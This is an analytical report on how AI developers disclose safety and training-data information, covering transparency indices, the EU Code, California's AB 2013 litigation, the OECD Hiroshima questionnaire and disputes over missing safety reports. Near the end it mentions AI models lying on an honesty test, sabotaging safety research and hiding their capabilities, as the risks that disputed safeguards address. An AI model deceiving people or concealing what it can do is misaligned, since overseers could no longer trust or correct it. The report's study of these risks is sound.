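The choice of companies matters just as much, because an average over published documents leaves out developers that published nothing. As of January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues had found four summaries from smaller developers and a Microsoft document that resembled the template, but none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The five documents averaged 77% for transparency. If the six missing summaries count as zeros, the average falls to 35%. The search may have missed some summaries, because the Act doesn't specify where to publish them. The EU also could not yet penalise developers for publishing late.

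### What the 2025 index found

The 13 companies averaged 40.7 points out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The table also shows what kind of customers each company serves, whether it had signed the EU's Code of Practice, and who wrote the report the team scored.

| Company | Score | Customers | EU Code | Report written by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Businesses | Full | Company |
| Writer | 72 | Businesses | Full | Company |
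| AI21 Labs | 66 | Businesses | None | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | Both | Full | Index team |
| Google | 41 | Both | Full | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | Businesses | Full | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | Both | Full | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Both | None | Index team |
| Meta | 31 | Consumers | None | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | Both | None | Index team |
| Mistral | 18 | Both | Full | Index team |
| Midjourney | 14 | Consumers | None | Index team |
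| xAI | 14 | Both | Safety chapter only | Index team |

Companies disclosed the least about their training data, earning 15% of the available points on basic properties such as its size and languages. They earned about a quarter of the points on computing power and on how people use the models. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed nothing about the environmental impact of training.

The gaps on safety are smaller but more worrying. Twelve companies published evaluations of what their models can do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Three published evidence that their safeguards work. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers can't tell whether a model had been trained on the problems it solved. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability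 results help sell a model, whereas reporting risks could expose the company to lawsuits.

Outsiders can fill some of these gaps. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) compared 186 reports that developers published alongside their models with 183 evaluations from other sources, on topics such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. Developers' reporting was sparse and had declined over time on bias and environmental impact. Outside evaluators covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly. But only the developer can authoritatively report where the training data came from or what the model cost, and in interviews developers said they gave such disclosures low priority unless customers or regulators wanted them.

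#### How much of the fall is real

Much of the drop from 58 to 40.7 comes from changes in the index rather than a decline in transparency. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Fifty-five were new, and the team created the other 36 by modifying, splitting or merging older ones, often with stricter requirements.

The list of companies changed too. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI entered the index in 2025 and averaged under 22 points. Nine companies appear in both editions, and their scores fell by an average of only five or six points, based on the changes Wan and colleagues report. Individual scores moved in both directions. Mistral fell by 37 points, Meta by 29 and OpenAI by 14, while IBM gained 31 and Writer 16.

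Several things can change at once, as they did for Mistral. In 2024 it wrote its own report, on a model whose weights anyone could download. In 2025 it didn't write one, and its flagship was a closed model.

The best evidence of a real decline is that some companies stopped publishing facts they had published before. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported that its training data contained 1.2 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider, but neither company disclosed this information in 2025. Meta had disclosed both the type and the number of chips it used for training, but in 2025 it disclosed only the type. Some companies did become more secretive, but the 17-point drop is not a reliable measure of how much.

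#### Business customers and consumers

The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points. The seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two consumer companies averaged 22.5. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business building a product on a model takes on some of the model's risk, so it demands information on data, testing and safeguards that ordinary users would have little use for.

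This explanation is plausible, but the sample is small and Amazon fits it badly. The top scorers also differ from frontier developers in other ways. IBM, for example, put the total cost of one of its Granite models at $10 million, so it may have fewer secrets worth protecting. The developers whose models probably used the most computing power were also the least open about how much they used.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, were in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues think such companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one. At least for this group, that is closer to the view that partial adoption is an easy way to gain reputation than to the view that it is a first step toward fuller adoption.

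### What companies publish when someone asks

The 2024 edition is the strongest evidence that asking companies for information leads them to publish more. In 2023 the team scored companies on information that was already public. In 2024 it kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to submit reports, and 14 did. On average, they published previously unpublished information on 16.6 indicators. Every company also scored in 2023 published something new. For AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, new information accounted for roughly half of their points.

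No law required the companies to disclose this information, but they had received a specific list of questions from people who would publish both the answers and the gaps. This suggests that some apparent secrecy is only neglect, because nobody had asked the right department. Some of the new information was minor, such as several companies' clarification that they used no human labour to create training data, but several also revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used.

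At the end of 2024, a study of 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration they would protect their model weights found no public information from 11 of them on how they were doing so. After the 2025 index included a question about this, eight of its 13 companies had disclosed their security measures. Wan and colleagues say that the index prompted some of these disclosures, and that sharing this level of detail poses little or no security risk.

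Participation is voluntary, and the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it didn't see itself as an AI developer. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged about twice as many points as those whose reports the index team wrote. Part of that gap exists because insiders have information that the index team doesn't, and part probably exists because secretive companies don't volunteer.

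A score alone also doesn't distinguish refusing a question from ignoring it. Anthropic gave the same reply on 27 indicators, that the information was proprietary. Google didn't disclose the information for 30, but for some of them it gave a specific reason that a reader can dispute, such as that details of training data could help someone poison the data. Both replies score zero, as silence would, so a scorer should record reasoned refusals in a separate column.

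### Signing the EU Code and disclosing more

The seven full signatories averaged 49 and the five non-signatories 34, which fits the idea that signing a code leads to disclosure. But if it did, xAI should have scored between the two groups, and it scored 14.

Several companies depart sharply from the pattern. Mistral, which signed the whole Code, scored 18, lower than Meta, which refused to sign any of it and still scored 31 after a steep fall. AI21 Labs, which hadn't signed either, scored higher than every full signatory except IBM and Writer. Without IBM, the full signatories' average drops to 42, and a gap that depends this much on one company can't support a general conclusion.

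The timing is a bigger problem than the sample size. Companies wrote their reports in May and June 2025, before the EU published the Code in July, so most of what the index measured can't be an effect of signing. Any link could easily arise because companies that already had good documentation found it easier to sign. And since most information under the Code goes to regulators, a signatory could comply fully and gain very little in an index of public disclosure. Wan and colleagues think the Code had not yet affected the transparency they measured, but they expect the Act's training-data summaries to raise later scores.

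### California's training-data law

California's AB 2013, a separate law from SB 53, has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data since January 1, 2026. The law lists 12 topics for the summary, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected them. The requirement applies to systems released since January 2022 (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

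Legislators weakened the bill while considering it. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), they changed "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary" after industry groups objected, and they agreed to accept broad ranges for the number of data points.

The summaries give correspondingly little detail. OpenAI's short summary lists broad categories: public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube, in which it says that datasets "may include" copyrighted material. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to cover every topic. Shen and colleagues judge none of the three summaries specific enough to protect anyone's personal data or copyright.

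A lenient scorer would still rate these documents quite highly. OpenAI says something about its sources, so it would earn the point for sources under a rule that accepts any answer on the topic. The transparency index requires the top five sources of each kind of data, so "publicly available data" would earn nothing. The same text can therefore earn a developer nearly all of the points or almost none, depending on the rule for awarding them.

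#### Why the duty produces so little

Shen and colleagues argue that data-transparency laws fail in three ways: the information they demand doesn't match their goals, nobody ensures that it is accurate, and even accurate information may change nothing.

Copyright shows the mismatch most clearly. An illustrator who wants to know whether a developer trained on a particular drawing can't find out from a summary, even an honest one. The illustrator would need what Shen and colleagues call membership access, a way to submit a work and get a yes or no, which AB 2013 doesn't require.

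Enforcement is weak as well. The law doesn't assign an enforcement agency or set its own penalty, so the state would probably have to sue under its general unfair competition law, where fines are at most $2,500 per violation. A frank summary could cost a developer far more by giving copyright owners material for a lawsuit, so a rational legal department will write a vague one. Consumers can't do much to punish a developer for being vague, because rival models are mostly trained on the same internet data.

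This criticism applies less to safety reporting, because a buyer can act on a disclosed risk or a missing test without knowing every document in the training data. But the advice to work out who will use an item, and what they need it to contain, applies to any reporting standard.

#### The trade-secret argument in court

xAI sued California days before the law took effect. Its complaint called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and said that training datasets are valuable precisely because they aren't public, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argues that forcing it to publish would take its property without compensation and compel it to speak, in breach of the Fifth and First Amendments. Even a partial list of sources, it says, could tell rivals what data to collect.

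In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues, but he did not rule that it is constitutional. According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, he accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but found that xAI had relied on generalities and hadn't shown how its data differed from its competitors'. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, which gets less First Amendment protection.

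xAI has published a summary too, in broad categories like OpenAI's. Mondaq argues that its case looks weaker because OpenAI and Anthropic complied without apparent difficulty. That is true of the summaries they actually wrote, but a vague summary is harmless to trade secrets because it says so little. The example doesn't show that a list of named sources would be harmless as well.

The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18, 2026. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reported that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's position and cited recent decisions that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The court had published no decision by November 28, and the duty remains in force.

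MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports the state's argument that the summaries give consumers important facts for choosing between models. The state also argues that the law asks only for high-level descriptions, so xAI need not reveal any secret. This second argument makes the law easier to defend but weakens the claim that the summaries help consumers. If California later sues a developer over a summary with too little detail, the developer can quote the state's own brief to argue that the law required only a high-level description.

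## Judging whether the answers are specific enough to check

A developer can answer every question in a reporting standard without telling readers anything they can check. For example, xAI wrote in its safety framework that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". Companies with excellent security and companies with almost none could both write that, because each decides for itself what is appropriate. A lenient scorer would count the security item as answered, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gave xAI 0% for it.

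A statement is specific to the extent that an outsider could check whether it is true or, if it is a commitment, whether the developer kept it. The outsider may be an auditor or a regulator. An auditor with access to company records can check many statements that the public can't, but even an auditor can't check a claim that relies on the word "appropriate".

### A test for a single statement

A specific commitment makes clear who will act, what prompts them, what they will do, what result counts, what follows and by when. It also makes clear whether the company already does this or only plans to. The table applies these questions to xAI's sentence and to a stronger passage from Amazon's framework, in which Amazon promises that the team that tests its models for dangerous capabilities will report certain results.

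| Part | Question | xAI on security | Amazon on test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who has to act? | The company in general | The team running the evaluation |
| Trigger | What prompts them? | Nothing named | A capability evaluation |
| Measure | What do they do? | Apply "appropriate" standards, none of them named | Report to the senior vice president for model development, the chief security officer and legal counsel |
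| Threshold | What result counts? | None | Any result above the "Critical Capability Threshold" |
| Consequence | What follows? | None | None in this passage |
| Date | By when? | None | None |
| Status | Practice or plan? | Practice | Standing commitment |

Amazon's passage has gaps too. It sets no deadline for the report and doesn't commit the executives to do anything once they have read it. The threshold is also only as clear as its definition elsewhere in the framework. But a test result above the threshold and no report to the chief security officer would prove that Amazon had broken its promise. No evidence could prove the same of xAI, because however poor its security turned out to be, it could maintain that it had thought the standards appropriate.

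Thresholds are often the hardest part to write well. Many developers promise to act when a model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone building a weapon, without defining "meaningful". One of OpenAI's thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research is more specific. A model reaches it if, for several months, it produces improvements as large as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. If such a step took 20 weeks in 2024, the threshold would be four weeks. People could still disagree over which improvements are equally large, but they could use evidence to argue their case.

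The questions need adjusting for claims about past work, such as the test results in a model report. The reader needs to know who ran the test, on which version of the model, when, with what result, and what the company did about it, none of which is included in a statement like "We conduct extensive testing."

A statement can pass the whole test and still describe a bad policy. A developer could set a precise threshold so high that its models became dangerous long before they reached it. The test only shows that outsiders have something definite to check and criticise.

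### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework shows what companies write when a standard lets them decide how much detail to give. It is a questionnaire, not a safety framework like the policies developers write for themselves. The G7 governments began the Hiroshima process in 2023 and agreed on a voluntary code of conduct that recommends 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched the questionnaire so that companies could report how they apply the code. The OECD publishes the answers but makes the companies responsible for their accuracy, according to the instructions in its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

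The original version had 39 questions in seven sections:

1. identifying and evaluating risks
2. managing risks and securing information
3. transparency reporting on advanced AI systems
4. organisational governance and incident management
5. labelling AI-generated content and tracing its origin
6. research on safety and on risks to society
7. advancing human and global interests

Companies answered in free text, with no page limit and no set structure. They also chose whether to describe a particular model or the whole company.

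In *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (2026), Bogen, Kerry and colleagues reviewed the first round of submissions for the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two American research and policy organisations. They read all 24 submissions received by late November 2025, surveyed 110 people and interviewed others who had designed or used the questionnaire. The companies ranged from frontier developers to telecommunications operators and firms with fewer than ten employees. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications listed 25 participants as of May 1, 2026 in its guide for companies, *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), and Meta and xAI were not among them.

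#### What the companies wrote

The submissions ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described practices across the whole company, ten combined company policy with material on specific models, and one concentrated on models. These differences make the submissions hard to compare and individual answers hard to check. For example, a company may truthfully write that it red-teams its models, meaning people attack them to find weaknesses, but a customer still can't tell whether anyone red-teamed the model they are about to buy.

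About a third of the submissions relied heavily on links to other documents. Some companies used links to add detail to an answer, while others gave a link instead of an answer. If a company later edits the linked page, readers can no longer tell what it reported in 2025. A similar share of companies referred readers back to their own earlier answers rather than answering each question separately.

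Several companies marked multiple questions "not applicable", which was often reasonable. TELUS Digital, for instance, did so because it doesn't deploy advanced AI systems, and companies that only build on other developers' models had little to report about training.

Most companies did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned or were trying out, which was the biggest obstacle to checking their answers. They also rarely gave numbers. They described safety evaluations without error rates or benchmark results, so readers could learn that a company ran tests but not how its models performed.

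The OECD (2025) was more positive about the early submissions, announcing that leading developers were taking "significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. That may well be true, but the evidence was the companies' own descriptions, many of which were too general to verify.

#### Why closely watched developers gave less detail

Bogen and colleagues found that companies under intense public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than others, even though they had ample capacity to provide it. Some developers of general-purpose models wrote at length about their institutions and procedures but were vague about how their policies worked in practice. Others gave short, uniform answers that pointed to their own system cards and policy documents. Smaller companies had fewer documents to link to and more often answered in the submission itself. They tended to give detailed answers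 on risk assessment and testing, where they were technically strong, but little detail on governance. Some also included promotional material.

Company size doesn't fully explain this pattern, because large enterprise technology companies also produced detailed technical submissions. The finding also covers only the submissions, and a frontier developer's system card may contain far more test results than a small company's whole report. But a developer that answers with a link leaves the reader to find the relevant passage and work out whether it answers the question. Bias against large technology companies is an unlikely explanation for the finding, since Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings.

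The lack of detail was partly due to the wording of the questions. Many took the form "Does your organization do X?", which can be fully answered with "yes". On privacy, companies typically wrote that they had policies and practices, but few explained what they did to obscure personal details in training data or to stop a model from revealing what users had typed. Companies gave even less detail about who was responsible for managing risks.

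A more specific question makes a vague answer look incomplete. Instead of asking "Does your organization test models before release?", the OECD could ask which team tests them, for which dangers, what result would delay a release, and when this last happened. Bogen and colleagues suggest similar follow-up questions, such as whether safety teams are independent of product teams and who has the authority to decide in high-risk situations. They also want the OECD to publish examples of good answers, and companies to indicate which parts of a report an independent auditor has checked. But they warn that asking for too much detail could discourage companies from participating, especially smaller ones.

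The loose format also made it hard to tell companies that reported thoroughly from those that complied in name only. According to the cheap-reputation view, this is when partial adoption is likely to stall. Companies with weaker practices have reason to oppose a format that would expose the difference.

#### What the companies got out of it

Participants told the OECD that filling in the questionnaire helped them build internal capacity and coordinate between departments, according to *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Bogen and colleagues likewise describe it as a useful opportunity for companies to clarify responsibilities, find gaps and bring scattered policies together. Participants could also hope to gain public trust and some influence over future rules.

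The internal benefits are plausible. To answer a question about incident reporting, someone has to find out who in the company handles incidents, and may discover that nobody does. But a company can learn this and still publish a vague answer, so these benefits are weak evidence that the public learned anything. Accounts of the benefits also come from organisations that chose to take part and completed the process.

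### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a new version of the questionnaire on May 28, 2026, mainly to attract smaller companies. It kept the seven sections but changed some of the questions, and replaced the free-text format with a mix of multiple-choice and written answers. Model developers, application developers and companies that deploy AI now get questions suited to their role. The OECD (2026) also added questions on AI agents and linked the questionnaire to its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, so that companies can identify which tools they use.

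By the time the new version launched, more than 50 organisations had pledged to use it, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Anthropic and Google took part in the first round but were not on that list, though companies can submit a report at any time without pledging. The OECD's next review will cover reports received by September 1, 2026.

Version 2.0 fixes some of the problems with the original. Multiple-choice answers are easy to compare, and tailoring questions to a company's role should reduce the number marked "not applicable". However, a ticked box in answer to "Does your organization do X?" gives no details of what the company does, and in the pilot the OECD made the text field for explaining a yes-or-no answer optional. Companies' answers could therefore become easier to compare but contain less that readers can check.

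Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, identify a more basic omission. The new questionnaire does not require a company to list the risks it faces or to connect each safeguard with the risk it addresses, so a company could describe its whole risk-management process without naming any risks. The questionnaire does refer to specific areas of risk, include questions on systemic risks with indicative thresholds, and invite companies to describe situations in which their systems could pose an intolerable risk.

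The link between a safety measure and the danger it addresses matters because the same measure can be adequate for one danger and useless for another. For example, a developer might accurately report that it red-teams its models and filters their outputs, even though the red team looked only for offensive language. Readers couldn't learn from that answer whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

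Evidence from large companies suggests that few will say which risk a measure addresses unless asked. Saeri and colleagues examined public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and found that 71 reported some measure against AI risks, but they rarely linked a measure to a specific risk. Companies also named familiar risks more often. Of the 13 that develop general-purpose AI, 11 acknowledged discrimination, but only two acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The sample, drawn up in December 2025, excluded OpenAI and Anthropic because neither was publicly listed. Both write about misalignment at length, so the figures are weak evidence about what those two disclose.

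ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within organisations. A company that follows it must list every control from a catalogue and justify in writing why it includes or excludes each one. If the Hiroshima questionnaire had a similar list, with a column for the risk each control addresses, a missing safeguard would show up as an empty cell.

### Scoring 12 safety frameworks

A developer writing its own safety framework has even more freedom than one answering a questionnaire, because it also chooses the questions. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI assessed the frameworks of 12 companies that had promised at the Seoul summit to publish one. They used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

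The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, and within each group the more important criteria carry more weight. Risk identification covers how a company finds dangers, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Risk analysis covers how much risk it will accept and which test results should trigger action. Risk treatment covers security, safeguards and monitoring. Governance covers who decides, who can object and who audits.

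For each criterion, a company could score 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. A framework that didn't mention the topic got zero, a bare mention got 10%, and a detailed treatment with only minor gaps got 75%. Wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". The team published a quotation and its reasoning for nearly every judgement, so readers can dispute individual scores.

| Group | Median company | Best company | Best score on every criterion combined |
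|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

Anthropic came first overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24%, but SaferAI had helped to write its framework. Google DeepMind scored 20%, xAI scored 16% and Cohere came last with 8%. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it replaced in February 2026.

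#### What the low scores mean

Stelling and colleagues scored only what the frameworks contain, leaving out model reports, research papers and unpublished work, so a score of 18% doesn't mean that a company does 18% of the safety work it should. They also deliberately chose a demanding benchmark, from industries that had decades to develop their methods. The scores depend on judgement, especially in the middle of the scale, and on the choice of documents. For example, Meta, which had written more explicit commitments, scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind, which relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". But AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers a wider range of safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

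The scores are better evidence of how little outsiders could check. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for putting numbers on the capabilities that would trigger action. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%, and companies mostly described research they hoped to do. None of the 12 promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

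Some commitments also depended on what competitors did. Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario, so if a rival released an equally capable model first, Meta's model might no longer meet it. An outsider would need to know the abilities of every competing model to check whether Meta had kept its commitment.

Companies were much more specific about security than about safeguards against misuse. Amazon scored 74% for protecting its models, with nearly three pages that named particular encryption standards, while the highest score for misuse safeguards was 40%. Security teams could borrow established standards from ordinary cybersecurity, but nothing comparable existed for AI safeguards, so some of the vagueness about them reflects the state of the science.

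#### Why the 54% figure matters

Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best provision that any of the 12 companies had published for each criterion. For example, suppose one company scored 90% and 10% on two equally weighted criteria, and another scored 10% and 50%. Their averages would be 50% and 30%, but a company that copied the better provision for each criterion would score 70%.

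This figure helps separate selective adoption from honest ignorance. A developer accused of omitting something can reply that nobody knows how to do it yet. That may be true for the 46 points above 54%, because no company had published a better provision. The reply is much less convincing for the 36 points between the median company and 54%, because at least one competitor had already published each of those provisions.

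The gap is widest in governance, at 55 points, and most of what is missing there requires no scientific breakthrough. G42 had a management committee for AI risk with named members, and nine of the other 11 companies scored zero on that item. Only Anthropic described in any detail a dedicated executive responsible for its safety policy. In risk analysis, the best provisions combined reach only 39%. No company expressed the risk it would accept in terms of both probability and severity, so criticising one developer for that omission would be unfair.

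The 54% figure is probably somewhat too high. Taking the highest of 12 partly subjective scores on every criterion tends to pick out inflated scores. Also, a provision that suits a large cloud company may not suit a startup. And 16 of the 65 best scores came from companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Those other companies may have found it easy to promise ambitious measures because they faced less pressure to carry them out. The figure is therefore stronger evidence that a company can publish such commitments than that it can keep them.

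Developers can reasonably argue for flexibility about methods. If nobody knows which safeguards will work on next year's models, a company that commits to one now may end up bound to the wrong one. But this argument doesn't justify leaving open who decides or when. Naver, a South Korean company, committed to evaluating its models every three months, or whenever their performance increased sixfold. It could make that commitment without knowing which dangers the evaluations would find, and so could the seven companies that scored 10% or less for the same item.

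## Comparing what developers report with what they do

Anyone with a calendar can check whether Naver evaluates its models every three months, as long as Naver publishes something each time. Most promises are harder to check. The triggering event may happen inside the company, or the company may get to decide whether it has happened at all. Outsiders can still find some broken promises by working from dates:

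1. Copy the exact words of a commitment, with the date and version of the document.
2. Find the event that should have triggered it, such as a deadline, a model release or a test result.
3. Look for the document or action that the developer promised.
4. Record how late it was or what it lacked, and note where the search looked.
5. Ask the developer for its account, and record a refusal to answer too.

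xAI's safety framework is a simple example. At Seoul, xAI promised to publish one by February 2025. It published a draft that month, but the draft consisted largely of placeholders, and a more complete version followed only in August, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The entry for step four is therefore "draft on time, framework six months late". Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that looks for violations of AI companies' safety policies.

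The August version included a rule that was unusually easy to check: xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the rule didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when the model acts as an agent, as coding models do. Either the rule covered fewer models than it appeared to, or xAI broke it within a week of publishing it. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, one percentage point below the limit.

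### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 the Biden White House obtained voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, and nine more signed over the following year. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the 16 companies had publicly documented by the end of 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using the commitments' original wording, and gave each company one point or none for each indicator. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on only about three-quarters of the 480 scores, largely because the commitments were vague, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

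The companies averaged 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places.

Companies did worst on protecting their model weights. Their average score for this commitment is 17% in the paper's abstract but 23% in its results section. The difference appears to come from Palantir, which gets none of the three available points in one count and all three in the other. Scores were also low for rewarding outsiders who report flaws (34%) and for red-teaming (35%). Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government. All 16 companies reported what their models could do.

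The highest average, 92% for marking AI-generated audio and images, is inflated because half of the companies got the points without making any models that produce either.

These scores measure public evidence of conduct rather than conduct itself. Only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish information, so a company could keep a promise and still score zero. A company could also earn a point for a promise it had broken, because Wang and colleagues used only the companies' own documents, leaving out leaks, press reports and outside analysis, and gave credit for a constructive step even if the company's other conduct worked against it. Meta, for example, earned the child-protection point for its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

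The study also didn't check particular events, so a company that documented its red-teaming and then skipped it for one release would have kept its point. Catching that requires starting with a specific release and checking whether the company red-teamed it.

Developers could make the search much easier. Wang and colleagues single out a web page where Anthropic lists its voluntary commitments next to the actions it says it has taken on each. The page saves critics from searching hundreds of documents and commits the company to a specific account of what it did, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic kept its promises.

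### Late and missing model reports in 2025

A model release is the easiest trigger to observe, because the developer announces it. In 2025, Google, OpenAI and xAI each released a prominent model without a model report:

| Model | Released | Model report | Developer's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25 | Mid-April | The first release was experimental |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 14 | None | Not a frontier model, so no separate report |
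| xAI's Grok 4 | July 9 | August 20 | An adviser said that xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities |

No American law then required these reports, so at worst the companies broke voluntary promises. Google and OpenAI had told the White House that they would report on new models more powerful than "the current industry frontier". OpenAI's reply about GPT-4.1 is plausible under that wording, because the company already offered stronger reasoning models. Google's reply that Gemini 2.5 Pro was "experimental" is weaker, because the label does not protect users from dangerous capabilities. Paying subscribers could use the model from the start, and Google promoted it as its most intelligent.

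xAI hadn't made the White House commitments, but at Seoul it had promised to be transparent about how it carried out its safety policy. If the adviser was right, xAI had done the tests and the failure was one of disclosure. For six weeks, though, users had no results with which to check that.

SB 53 leaves less room for these explanations. It covers models based on their training compute, so a developer cannot avoid the law by using its own definition of "frontier". According to the text that AGORA reproduces, it also counts a model as deployed once a third party can use it, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google could argue that an experimental release falls under that exception, but the argument would be harder to make for a subscription product.

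### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on February 5, 2026. It was the first model that the company treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity, a classification that triggers extra safeguards under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that, days later, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by omitting required safeguards against misalignment, such as a model sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

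The two sides disagree more about what OpenAI had promised than about what it did. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring of internal use ran after the fact, and so could not prevent harm well enough to meet the framework's standard for internal deployment. But OpenAI argued that the standard didn't apply. It said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant the standard to cover only models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods.

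In April 2025, ten months before the dispute, Zach Stein-Perlman's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of High cybersecurity capability, at least for large-scale internal use, but added "probably". This supports the Midas Project's interpretation as the natural one, but also suggests that OpenAI didn't invent the ambiguity in February. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote on X that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

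Even on OpenAI's interpretation, someone has to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it had no robust test for this and relied on proxies, backed by its internal experts' judgement. The outside evidence is mixed. *Model Evaluation*, by the security firm Irregular, found that the model completed none of the multi-stage scenarios and was weak at long-horizon planning. But OpenAI's system card reports that US government testers saw the model make meaningful progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours of work. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

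If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI released the model without a safeguard that its framework required, which is policy–practice decoupling. If OpenAI is right, it kept its promise, but the published text misled careful readers about its terms. The text also made the safeguard depend on a capability that OpenAI couldn't measure reliably. A regulator would respond to the first failure with enforcement and to the second by requiring clearer thresholds.

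A developer that judges whether its models have reached its own triggers also has a motive to find that they haven't. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's safety policy, describing "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. OpenAI may not have either, but outsiders can't tell from a finding that rests partly on unpublished expert judgement.

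The complaint is also legally complicated because it treats OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework as binding under SB 53, although the company has a separate compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI told Nolan it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, so the public doesn't know whether the state examined the complaint.

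### Gemini 3 Deep Think

A week after GPT-5.3-Codex came out, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer reasoning about a problem. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Gallagher therefore asked Google whether it had published any.

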